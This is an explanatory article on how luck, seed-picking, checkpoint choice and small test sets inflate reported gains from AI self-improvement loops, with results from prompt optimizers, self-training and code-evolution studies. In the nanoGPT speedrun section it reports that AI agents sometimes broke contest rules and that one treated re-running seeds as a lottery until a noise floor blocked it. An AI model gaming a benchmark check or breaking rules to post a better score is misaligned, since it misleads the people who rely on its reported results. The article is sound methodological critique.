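Variety hardly changed in the first generation, so an experiment that stopped there would have missed most of the decline. These measurements don't cover task accuracy, which could still improve as a loop's outputs become more alike.

The seed also contributed to the decline. In this series, the researchers reused the same random numbers in every generation for 30% of the sampling. The variety of the text from that part fell from 0.992 to 0.261, while the variety of the rest fell from 0.999 to 0.905. Developers often fix a seed to make an experiment repeatable, but this can change the result when a model trains on its own output in a loop.

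#### Verdicts that change on re-scoring

Some papers reduce a learning curve to a yes-or-no result, such as whether an agent learned the task. Reveron-Fonseca counted a task as learned once two consecutive checkpoints succeeded on at least 75% of 32 validation maps. By this rule, 26 of the 30 memory agents learned to find the ball. When Reveron-Fonseca retested the same checkpoints with new random choices, the result changed for 8 of the 30.

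Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in these verdicts. The agents finished not far above the 75% threshold, and the noise in a score on 32 maps was roughly 5 points, so chance often determined whether two scores in a row reached the threshold. Reveron-Fonseca estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that learn the task takes 93 seeds, compared with only 11 for a 10-point difference in final success. Re-scoring does help here, since evaluating each checkpoint three times reduces the 93 seeds to 46.

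#### Choosing a checkpoint fairly

Developers may have good reasons to prefer an earlier checkpoint, especially if the model gets worse later. They can choose it by its selection score and report its held-out score. In the second half of the study, Reveron-Fonseca chose each agent's checkpoint by its validation score and then tested it on 64 new maps, which stayed sealed until the analysis plan was final. The memory agents succeeded in 95.0% of episodes on these maps.

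When a paper doesn't explain how its authors chose a checkpoint, the curve of scores over training may show whether they picked a lucky one. A high score is more likely to be luck if the checkpoints just before and after it score much lower. It is also suspicious if the curve ends right after the headline score, or if the new method and the baseline stop at different points without an explanation. Comparing the last checkpoints of both methods, or the averages of their last few, removes most of the advantage of choosing a checkpoint.

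### Hyperparameters

Other people can reuse a good hyperparameter setting, unlike a lucky seed. Searching over many settings still inflates the best score, but tuning the new method and the baseline unequally is often the bigger problem.

To separate good settings from luck, Weights & Biases' *Meaning and Noise in Hyperparameter Search* describes training one network 210 times with only the seed changing, then training 210 versions of it with different settings and a fixed seed. If scores vary no more between settings than between seeds, the differences found by the search are mostly luck. Fixing the seed doesn't remove noise from the second group, because a new learning rate changes the training path even when the initial weights are the same. The variance due to the settings is therefore roughly the second group's variance minus the first's.

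Researchers have known about both problems for years. As Reveron-Fonseca recounts, Henderson and colleagues showed in 2018 that results in deep reinforcement learning could change with the seed and implementation details. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best score for each number of hyperparameter settings tried, so that readers can compare methods at equal effort.

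#### A clear difference can still be unfair

SWE-smith, an earlier method of producing training data for coding agents, reached 32.6% on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen 2.5-32B. Shen and colleagues applied it to the newer Qwen 3-32B and got 25.3%, barely above the 24.4% they list for that model without this training. They suggest SWE-smith's developers had unintentionally tuned the method to the older model.

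This affects Shen and colleagues' own comparison. With the same base model, teacher model and number of training examples, their method scored 30.0% and SWE-smith scored 25.3%. The difference is about four times the noise, so it almost certainly isn't luck. But they had developed their method on Qwen 3, which gave it an advantage that running more seeds wouldn't reveal. A test on Qwen 2.5 would show how much of the 4.7-point difference depends on the base model. Shen and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test other base models, and they warn that their gains may not transfer beyond the Qwen and GLM families.

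Reveron-Fonseca's memory agents beat the memoryless ones by 25 points on average and were ahead on 29 of 30 seeds, with one tie. The gap was real and repeatable, but most of it arose because the memoryless agents had no way to track time. Each episode had a time limit, and early success earned a higher reward. When Reveron-Fonseca gave memoryless agents of the same size the current time step as an extra input, they reached 91.7% on the sealed maps, compared with 95.0% for the memory agents.

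#### When poor tuning hurts the new idea

Unequal tuning can also favour the existing method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two AI agents that searched for better ways to train a small language model. When the agents tried a new optimizer, the rule for updating a model's weights, they didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate. In those cases the existing optimizer had an advantage, because its settings suited it and the new one ran with settings chosen for something else.

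Prime Intellect's researchers thought this led the agents to abandon promising ideas too early, citing the optimizers Shampoo and SOAP as an example. Both agents' final recipes used SOAP for part of the network. A loop's rejection of an idea is therefore weak evidence against it unless the idea had a fair amount of tuning.

Reveron-Fonseca shows how to tune two memoryless designs fairly. Each was trained at the same three learning rates, on three seeds that were not used again in the study, and its rate was chosen by a rule written beforehand, which was to take the one with the best average validation score. One design did best at the usual rate. The other scored 0.42 at a lower rate and only 0.31 and 0.12 at the other two, so using the usual rate would have understated its performance.

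To detect unequal tuning, readers can check how many settings the developers tried for each method and over what range. If a baseline's best value lies at the edge of the range, a value outside it might work better. A baseline score copied from an older paper usually comes from a different model or test setup. If the developers tuned only their own method, the simplest remedy is to rerun the baseline with the same tuning budget.

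### Contest rules against seed-picking

Open contests give entrants a strong reason to pick lucky seeds, so organizers have written rules against it. Some of the strictest are in OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best small language model in under ten minutes. A new record must improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats, and the entrant must submit enough training logs to show this at p < 0.01. Entrants may tune hyperparameters over many runs, but they can be disqualified for searching for lucky seeds. Entries that only make the same training run faster are exempt from the statistical requirement.

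The margin and the p-value together determine how far an entrant must beat the old record. If the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats and the old record is treated as exact, an entrant with three logs has to beat it by an average of about 0.013 nats to pass, and an entrant with ten logs by about 0.007. With ten logs, a useless change would have to beat the record by more than ten standard errors by chance, so even someone who tried thousands of useless changes would almost certainly never get a false record, provided they submitted every run of the version they entered.

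The rule is much weaker if entrants choose which logs to submit. Suppose a change improves the loss by 0.003 nats, less than the margin, and its developer trains 100 models and submits the best ten. On average, those ten would look about 0.0065 nats better than the record. They would also be unusually close together because they all come from the top of the range, so the entry would easily pass. Zanolini and Le point out this weakness in the nanoGPT speedrun, where entrants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post.

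Contestants can search for favourable test inputs even when the score has no noise. In ECDSA.Fail, a contest to design quantum circuits, the test inputs depend on the submitted file, which contains a number that doesn't affect the circuit. Entrants could keep changing that number before submitting until it produced favourable inputs. Zanolini and Le report that entrants did this for 19 of the 400 accepted entries, and recommend drawing the inputs after submission to prevent it.

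#### Ten thousand runs and one record

Prime Intellect entered a track of the nanoGPT speedrun in which contestants try to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible. They may change only the optimizer and related settings, and a result must clear a statistical noise floor, which the organizers added to prevent "seed hacking". Prime Intellect used two agents, Claude Code and Codex, which did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and used roughly 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Claude Code set the record at 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry, and Codex reached 2,950.

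The agents repeated their best recipes, which reduced the winner's curse from picking the best of 10,000 runs. The luckiest of 10,000 equally good runs would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. One of Claude Code's results, at 2,950 steps, was based on 31 runs. Even if one of those was the luckiest of the 10,000, it would have raised their average by only about an eighth of a standard deviation, as long as the other 30 were new runs. With the eight runs behind one of Codex's results, it would have added about half a standard deviation.

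The noise floor also seems to have stopped at least one doubtful result. In its log, Claude Code described trying new seeds for one candidate as a lottery, then wrote that the noise floor had blocked it. A lucky seed is therefore unlikely to explain the 60-step record.

A threshold for each entry doesn't limit how many recipes are tested. If a rule lets through 1% of recipes that fall just short of the target, and an agent puts 500 such recipes through the full test, about five would pass. Agents in this contest produce many of these borderline recipes because they keep lowering the number of steps until a recipe only just works. These false passes would probably take a few steps off a record rather than create a large false improvement.

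Repeating runs with new seeds also can't show whether a recipe suits the contest's validation text better than other text. If all 10,000 runs use the same text to measure progress, a recipe that happens to suit it will do well on every seed. The bias may be small, but measuring it would require comparing the old and new recipes on fresh validation text.

The threshold is an even weaker measure of how good the agents are at research. Prime Intellect's researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents, but also when an agent broke the rules, concentrated too much on one method or needed a restart. They say one early clarification of the goal mattered a lot. After a restart, Claude Code found one of its main ideas, an optimizer called Contra-Muon, in a human's public entry. When the researchers required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

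A fair comparison between the agents and people would also need the people's failed runs, which the public list of records leaves out. Prime Intellect published the logs of its roughly 10,000 runs, so readers at least know how many runs the agents made.

Contest organizers can do the final runs themselves so that entrants can't choose which logs to submit. Zanolini and Le describe a contest to speed up code for AI chips in which the organizer reruns the top 25 entries at least three times on held-out data. The reruns also test whether an entry works beyond the data its developers used. They don't show how many versions the developers tried first, so organizers who want to compare search methods as well as results have to ask for every run.

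## Loops that choose their own winners on a small test

Most self-improvement loops score every candidate on the same few items in every round, so the scores used to pick winners can increasingly reflect luck. Contest organizers, by contrast, can rerun the leading entries on fresh data.

### How luck stays in the score

Chen and colleagues analyse a loop in which no candidate is better than the starting version. If the errors in the scores are independent, the selection score still rises by an average of σ × m(N + 1) after N candidates, but the average true gain is zero.

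The invoice loop tries 80 candidates on 50 invoices, starting from a score of 60%. If none of the candidates helped, its selection score would still climb to about 77%. The program would accept 3.3 changes on average over the twenty rounds, about two of them in the first five rounds and fewer than one in the last ten. The score would therefore rise quickly and then level off, a pattern people tend to read as a system learning and nearing its limit.

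The current winner keeps any luck in its score because the loop doesn't test it again. In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, the program stored every answer, so an instruction kept its first score for the rest of the run. Scoring it again on the same items wouldn't have helped much, since an instruction that happens to suit those items would suit them again.

The incumbent's lucky score also makes it harder for later candidates to replace it, as with seed 137 in autoresearch. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 62%. The table gives the chance that a new candidate beats the incumbent on 50 invoices, assuming their errors are independent.

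| Candidate's true accuracy | Incumbent scored 62%, its true accuracy | Incumbent scored 70% by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (better) | 67% | 23% |
| 58% (worse) | 24% | 3% |

The lucky score blocks most good candidates but also nearly all the bad ones, which may be a good trade when most proposals are harmful.

Hu and Tang have some evidence that it is. In one setting, they drew a new 64-item selection set every round, so that no luck carried over. Over three seeds, the loop accepted 33 changes instead of 16, the harmful share rose from 25% to 39%, and the average held-out gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This is only a hint, because there were only three seeds and the loops with new items also had fewer usable candidates per round. Still, it means that drawing a fresh small test each round isn't an obvious fix.

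### The same loop with 16 items and with 256

Hu and Tang's main study used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, which rewrote their own instructions for three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types by the kind of answer they call for. In Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, and in GSM8K it solves grade-school mathematics problems. Each loop started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question," and ran for twenty rounds, with four rewrites per round. The model based the rewrites on four of its mistakes, drawn from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The study held out another 600 items.

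The researchers fixed the design and their hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes into the experiment, when 16 of 336 runs had finished. The table gives averages over eight seeds, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 64 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final inflation, 16 items | Final inflation, 256 items |
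|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in three settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

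The Banking77 loops with 16 items are the clearest warning. Their selection scores rose 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so anyone who had only the logs would have counted them as a success.

On TREC, the small test exaggerated the gain and also left the loop with worse instructions. The 1.5B model gained 10.5 points more with 256 test items than with 16. The larger test requires sixteen times as many answers.

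Several of the hypotheses failed. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to raise held-out gains on GSM8K as well, but the difference was only 1.6 points (p = 0.48). They also expected the Banking77 loops with 16 items to end up worse than they started, because an earlier experiment with three seeds had shown a loss of 5.4 points. With eight new seeds, the loss was 0.6 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Two stricter rules for accepting changes also failed to beat keeping the top scorer.

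The timing of the inflation fits the lock-in account. With 16 items, a change accepted in the first round looked 9.1 points better than it was. Changes accepted later, against an incumbent that the loop had already selected on those items, looked only 5.2 points better than they were, whereas the researchers' model for fresh items predicts 9.7. Lock-in slowed the build-up of luck but didn't stop it. The accepted changes added about 14 points of overstatement to the average run in total, and a little under half of that came after the first accepted change.

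The models here are small, the tasks are short, and the loops change only an instruction, so the exact effect sizes won't carry over to a coding agent. The effect should still go in the same direction, because it follows from noisy scores and repeated selection.

### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang then tested two published tools for improving prompts. GEPA has a language model analyze failures and rewrite a program's instructions. It returns the version that scores best on a validation set it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and searches among them using the same kind of validation set. In both cases, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions.

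The next table gives GEPA's average gains over five seeds, each with a budget of 1,000 scored answers.

| Task | Validation items | Gain on the validation set | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

On TREC with 16-item validation sets, the measured gain was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. About 14 of the 19.6 extra points came from the winner's inflated score. The rest came from the starting program, which happened to score about 5 points too low on those sets.

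The held-out gain hardly depended on the size of the validation set, unlike in the TREC loops. GEPA has a fixed budget of answers, so a smaller validation set leaves more of them for searching. When the researchers extended the budget to 2,250 answers, GEPA kept an average of 91 programs with 16 validation items and gained 18.5 points on held-out TREC items. With 256 validation items, it kept only 9 programs and gained 19.0 points. Having more programs to choose from about made up for the less reliable selection.

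MIPROv2 had almost the same pool of instructions with either validation set, so the smaller one had no such advantage. On TREC, MIPROv2 gained 11.4 held-out points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16, and it did better with 256 on all five seeds. On Banking77 with 16 items, it returned programs that were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting one, although their validation scores showed a 5-point gain. Sixteen items are also too few to separate many candidates. In three of the ten 16-item runs, six to nine instructions tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the original.

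This problem applies to the score a user sees after running such a tool on a few examples of their own. It doesn't affect GEPA's published results, because its developers report accuracy on separate test sets.

### Self-training compared with an untrained copy

A loop that retrains a model usually selects training examples rather than candidates. The model answers problems, a filter keeps some of the answers, and the model trains on those. Noise then enters when researchers count the test problems the model has started or stopped solving.

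Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of such training on Qwen3-8B, using 256 problems per round, none of which appeared in the tests. One version, STaR, kept answers that matched the correct solution. Another kept answers that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts, and a third used that majority vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-8B on correct answers from a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, and ran the same tests on a copy without any of this training.

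One way to measure new ability is to take the problems a model never solved in 128 attempts and count how many it solves at least once after training. When the researchers tested the untrained copy twice, it solved 7 of 25 such problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, on the second test, each through a single lucky answer. That rate of 28% compares with 32% for STaR and 17 to 36% for the three majority-vote runs.

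Requiring two correct answers lowered the untrained copy's rate to zero in one comparison, but the rate was 5.8% across all 110 such comparisons that the study's evaluations of the untrained model allowed. That is slightly above the 4.8% measured for majority-vote training, so the requirement did not solve the problem, and one comparison was too few to estimate the noise floor reliably.

The researchers' replacement pools eleven evaluations of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and tests each problem separately for a significant improvement. When they held out each of the eleven evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test found no improvements. The last column below covers the 22 AIME problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

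| Source of the training signal | Change in AIME accuracy, by seed | Rarely solved problems improved, by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Majority vote as a reward | +1.6 | 1 |
| Correct solutions (STaR) | +1.8 | 2 |
| Stronger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

A team that ran only the first majority-vote seed could have published a gain of 3.3 points. The average gain over three seeds is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 7. Each accuracy is calculated from 7,680 answers, so evaluation noise is about half a point, and the spread between seeds comes almost entirely from training.

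STaR did better on problems of middling difficulty, where accuracy rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points on all three seeds. This gain is real, but it is net of losses. In the largest test, of 1,163 problems, the model usually failed 106 that it had usually solved before STaR training. An untrained copy given the same number of evaluations would show about eight such reversals. The majority-vote runs on middling problems were again inconsistent, with changes of +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points.

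The reinforcement learning runs show that a loop's own signal can improve while its performance gets worse. All three AIME seeds collapsed into endless repetition. Partway through one collapse, the accuracy of the majority vote on the training problems rose from 78% to 85%, while the share of test answers that ran out of space before finishing rose from 47% to 96%.

Xu and colleagues trained one model briefly, so their results don't rule out larger gains from longer self-training. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, even the stronger model's advantage was not significant.

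### Agents that keep lessons from single tasks

Ye and colleagues tested two ways for a web-browsing agent to learn from its own notes. Agent Workflow Memory saves the steps of successful attempts, and ReasoningBank saves lessons from successes and failures. Neither checks a note on other tasks before keeping it, so the selection set for each note is in effect a single task.

A map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, and the agent saved the method in its notes and used it again on later tasks. As in lock-in, early luck had a lasting effect, because the agent relied on the method more often the earlier it entered the notes in a run.

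This may be one reason results vary more when the agents learn. The researchers ran each method three times on twelve groups of tasks, and in 17 of the 24 cases the scores varied more than those of the same agent without notes.

On the 812 tasks of WebArena, the agent without notes solved 54.8%. ReasoningBank raised this to 56.3%, a gain of 1.5 points that could easily be chance (p = 0.23), and Agent Workflow Memory lowered it to 54.1%. ReasoningBank's effect varied widely between groups of tasks. It gained 7.0 points on shopping tasks and 5.4 on tasks in GitLab, a site for software projects, but lost 4.6 on maps and 6.2 on tasks that involve several sites. Reporting only the shopping and GitLab results would have made the method look successful.

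Even the gain on shopping tasks depended on WebArena's default order, which starts with easy tasks. In two shuffled orders, ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7% overall, an average of 4.5 points below the agent without notes. Its shopping score also fell below the baseline. Giving the note-writing model more information, including the grading criteria, recovered only part of the loss.

ReasoningBank did beat the baseline on a second benchmark, VisualWebArena, by 1.1 and 1.5 points in the shuffled orders. The original results for these methods may also have been real for the agents of the time. ReasoningBank's developers reported an increase from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks. Ye and colleagues' newer agent solved 55.3% of those tasks without any notes, so it probably no longer needed many of the lessons.

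### A loop that uses no test scores

A loop could avoid the problems of selecting on a small test by not using a test to select. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop called ELITE that chooses changes without using benchmark scores. In each of ten rounds, a coding agent proposes seven improvements to its own code and builds each one separately. A program checks that the seven versions run. The language model then reads their code, decides which changes fit together and writes one new agent that combines them.

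Without the checks, the final agents averaged 52.0% over three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%. But whether a program runs can be determined almost exactly, so luck does little to help a candidate pass this test.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model in all three. Each score below is an average of three runs.

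| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

(The starting agent's scores appear without a spread, so they may come from single evaluations.)

In the first column, the two rival loops' scores are selection scores, because those loops used the 60 tasks to guide their search, while ELITE's score is held out. The rivals' large gains nearly vanished on the other two benchmarks. The winner's curse could explain this, but the benchmarks also contain different kinds of task, and an agent may improve at one kind without improving at another. Testing the rivals on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Pro would have distinguished between these explanations.

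#### What 50 or 60 tasks can establish

The uncertainty depends on how many tasks each agent solved that the other failed. Without results for each task, a reader can calculate only two extremes. The interval is narrowest if the better agent solved every task the other did and some more, and much wider if the two agents succeeded and failed independently.

| Difference | Size | 95% interval, narrowest case | 95% interval, independent results |
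|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE over the start, SWE-bench Pro | 25.6 points | 15 to 37 | 10 to 41 |
| ELITE over the start, SWE-bench Verified | 9.3 points | 1 to 17 | −9 to 27 |
| ELITE over the start, Polyglot | 5.3 points | −1 to 12 | −13 to 24 |
| ELITE over the Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 10.0 points | 2 to 18 | −8 to 28 |

The truth probably lies between the two, since different agents tend to fail on the same hard tasks. The gain on SWE-bench Pro holds up either way, but the other gains are differences of only a few tasks. Even if an ELITE agent solved every SWE-bench Verified task that the starting agent solved, plus five more, an exact test would give p = 0.06.

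In three runs on SWE-bench Verified, ELITE scored 72%, 74% and 74%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 64%, 64% and 62%. Every run used the same 50 tasks, so the close agreement between runs doesn't show how the agents would do on other tasks. Using all 500 tasks in the benchmark would cut the width of the confidence intervals by about two thirds.

Results with other models make it more likely that the gain is real. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE gained 8.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11.3 on Polyglot. When it started from an established agent that ran on Claude Opus 5.5, it gained 8.0 and 6.0 points. All six differences on these two benchmarks are positive, but they come from the same 100 tasks.

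The researchers also had some room for selection. They compared three, five, seven and nine proposals per round on the same test tasks, and seven, the number they used for their main results, had the best average. Its advantage over nine was only half a point, so this selection can't have added much.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of selecting by score. It kept the seven separate versions but, instead of combining them, chose the one that solved the most of 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. That agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 6 points more than ELITE, but 3 points less on SWE-bench Verified and 7 less on Polyglot. One would expect this pattern if the loop fitted its agent to the test. It could also be chance, since there was only one run and the gaps on the other two benchmarks were about two and four tasks.

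### Which gains survived held-out scoring

Most of the large gains that survived began from a weak starting point. When Hu and Tang ran their loop with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from one sentence, held-out accuracy rose by 37 to 39 points on TREC and 13 to 15 on Banking77 for every size of selection set. The first round produced 90 to 112% of the final gain, so the other nineteen rounds together added little or slightly lowered accuracy.

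The researchers then restarted the loop from an instruction that one of these runs had produced. The table gives averages over eight seeds, four of which they added after seeing the results of the first four.

| Task | Selection items | Gain on the selection set | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| TREC | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

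With 16 items, the loop made no real gains, though its log recorded double-digit progress. With 256, it found modest improvements. GEPA behaved similarly when the researchers restarted it from its own best program. With 16 items, its measured gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

ELITE also made most of its progress at the start. In the one run that Ren and colleagues traced in detail, the first accepted change took the agent from 60.0% to 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro, and four more together added 5 points, or three tasks. Six of the seven versions in that first step scored at least 76.7% on their own. The starting agent could edit a file only by rewriting all of it, so almost any sensible repair would have helped.

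A person might have made some of these improvements just as quickly. Hu and Tang wrote a 141-word instruction that defined the 50 TREC categories, and it raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 20.4 for the loop with 256 items. But the instruction raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by less than one point, while the loop raised it by 24.2. The Qwen2.5 loops on TREC also made at least about half of their gains after the first round.

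When the starting point was already competent, gains held up mainly if the loop had a long test or reliable outside information, such as correct solutions or a stronger model's answers. A large held-out gain starting from a one-line prompt is therefore a poor guide to how much the same loop will improve an already tuned system.

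## Comparing a loop with random sampling at the same cost

A held-out score can show that a loop's output is better than the starting version, but not that the loop was needed to find it. If a model writes 80 versions of a page of instructions, a few will probably be good, even without feedback on their scores. Researchers can test whether the loop helped by drawing outputs independently from the same model, scoring them and keeping the best, at the same total cost as the loop. If the loop's result is better than this control's, the difference is what its feedback adds.

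### Setting up a fair control

One run of the invoice loop scores 80 candidates. For the control, the developers send the first round's prompt to the same model 80 times, in separate sessions, so that it never sees an earlier attempt. They score all 80 candidates on the same 50 invoices, then test the best one on the 500 held-out invoices. On the held-out invoices, the original instructions scored 61% and the loop's runs averaged 66%. If the control reaches 65%, sampling and selection account for 4 of the 5 points and feedback adds 1. If it reaches 67%, the feedback made the search worse.

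The control needs repeating, because its result also varies by chance. The developers could write 400 versions once, then repeatedly draw 80 of them at random to see how well the best version in each draw usually does.

| What must be equal | How a difference misleads |
|---|---|
| Model | A stronger model writes better candidates, and the loop gets the credit |
| Prompt and expert hints | Advice that only one side receives looks like a more efficient search |
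| Search space | One side may be able to reach solutions that the other can't express |
| Number of scored candidates and total cost | The side with more candidates has more chances to find a good or lucky one |
| Effort per answer | A loop may produce an agent that tries every task ten times, which would have helped the starting agent too |
| Final scoring | A selection score on one side and a fresh score on the other gives the first side the benefit of the winner's curse |

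Researchers can't always match a loop and random sampling on money, time and number of scored candidates at once. A loop's prompts get longer as they add earlier attempts, so 80 candidates from a loop usually cost more than 80 independent ones. Researchers have to decide which of the three is the real constraint.

### Code evolution against two simple controls

Gideoni and colleagues compared code-evolving loops with two controls. Independent sampling gives the model the same prompt every time. Sequential sampling starts the same way, then shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for more. Both controls use scores only to pick the final program, not to choose what the model sees.

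| Tasks | Budget for each task | Loop | Independent sampling against the loop | Sequential sampling against the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 2 better, 2 equal, 5 worse | 4 better, 2 equal, 3 worse |
| 10 machine learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 better, 8 worse | 6 better, 4 worse |
| 10 optimization tasks | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 better | 8 better |

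The nine mathematical problems came from the original AlphaEvolve paper. ShinkaEvolve is an open-source loop of the same kind, and $20 paid for 500 to 800 of its generations. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four problems and lost on five, while sequential sampling matched or beat it on six. Both did surprisingly well for controls that fit in one file of code. Showing the model earlier programs seems to have helped a little, but choosing those programs by score had no clear benefit.

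Seeing earlier work mattered more in the machine learning competitions, where independent sampling beat the specialized loop only twice. On the optimization tasks, both controls easily beat the loop. The researchers suggest that ShinkaEvolve wasted some of its 50 programs on partial edits, or kept developing an early idea for too long.

Running ShinkaEvolve was the expensive part of the study, so it was run only once per mathematical problem. A second run might give different results on some of them. One problem is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for this problem includes the best known result and some expert advice, such as varying the sizes of the circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published record in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with the plain prompt used for the main comparison.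 Its score in the main comparison appears to equal that record, so that single run may have been lucky.

Six runs are weak evidence about whether the hints helped. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three runs with hints would succeed by chance one time in five. But the result agrees with what Georgiev and colleagues saw with AlphaEvolve, where expert advice nearly always helped.

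The way people formulate a problem can matter more than the search method. On one inequality, where lower is better, ShinkaEvolve and both controls reached 0.3521, the same as AlphaEvolve and slightly better than the earlier record of 0.3523. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimize and allowed more kinds of function, and all three methods reached 0.3482 for another $20. The new formulation improved the result about twenty times as much as the search had, so a loop given that formulation would have looked far better than a control without it.

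Tests with a small budget may also understate what a loop can do. On one geometry problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while both controls reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had much more money and expert knowledge, and the comparison can't separate the effects of money and expertise.

### Automatically designed agents

Gideoni and colleagues also compared methods for designing *scaffolds*, which are programs that call a language model several times to answer one question. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 scaffolds, a loop called ADAS evaluated up to 90, and independent sampling evaluated 50. Each method picked a winner using questions from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and the researchers tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

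Every winning scaffold scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions. A hand-made scaffold, which asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5. Nobody had selected it on the 2024 questions, so its loss is a rough estimate of how much harder the 2025 questions were. The rest of the winners' drop is probably mostly the winner's curse. All the winners scored lower than the hand-made scaffold on the 2025 questions. When the researchers scored the winners ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat a run of the independently sampled one 49% of the time.

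ADAS assumes that a *meta agent*, an agent that designs other agents, learns from its earlier designs. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this assumption by changing what the meta agent could see. The table averages results over four sets of questions and three runs.

| Designs shown to the meta agent | Best design's selection score | Its held-out score |
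|---|---|---|
| All designs so far, as in ADAS | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven starting designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

All three methods improved on the best starting design, which scored 49.0 on held-out questions. The meta agent did worse when it was shown all its previous designs than when it was shown none. Showing it only the best designs removed this disadvantage but did not beat showing it none. The 0.7-point difference between those two versions is too small to interpret, because scores on one set of questions had a standard deviation of up to 10 points between runs.

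Even a real improvement may not recover the cost of the search. El and colleagues calculated how many questions a designed agent must answer before its cost per correct answer, including the design cost, falls below that of the best starting agent. For agents designed without looking at earlier designs, the number was about 15,000 on two of the four question sets. In every other case, the designed agent's cost per correct answer never fell below the starting agent's.

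### Improving the harness or trying the task again

A model's *harness* is the code around it, including its prompts, tools and memory. In harness evolution, an agent studies results on a set of tasks and rewrites the harness to improve them. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether using the same number of attempts to solve the tasks directly would work better. They gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table shows results averaged over three models.

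| Method | Solved without access to tests | Solved at least once, with access to tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the starting harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Harness evolution did worse than independent attempts in both columns. With access to tests, its five attempts solved 79% of the tasks at least once. A single attempt with the best evolved harness solved 69.7%, so most of the gain from 67.6% to 79% came from having five chances.

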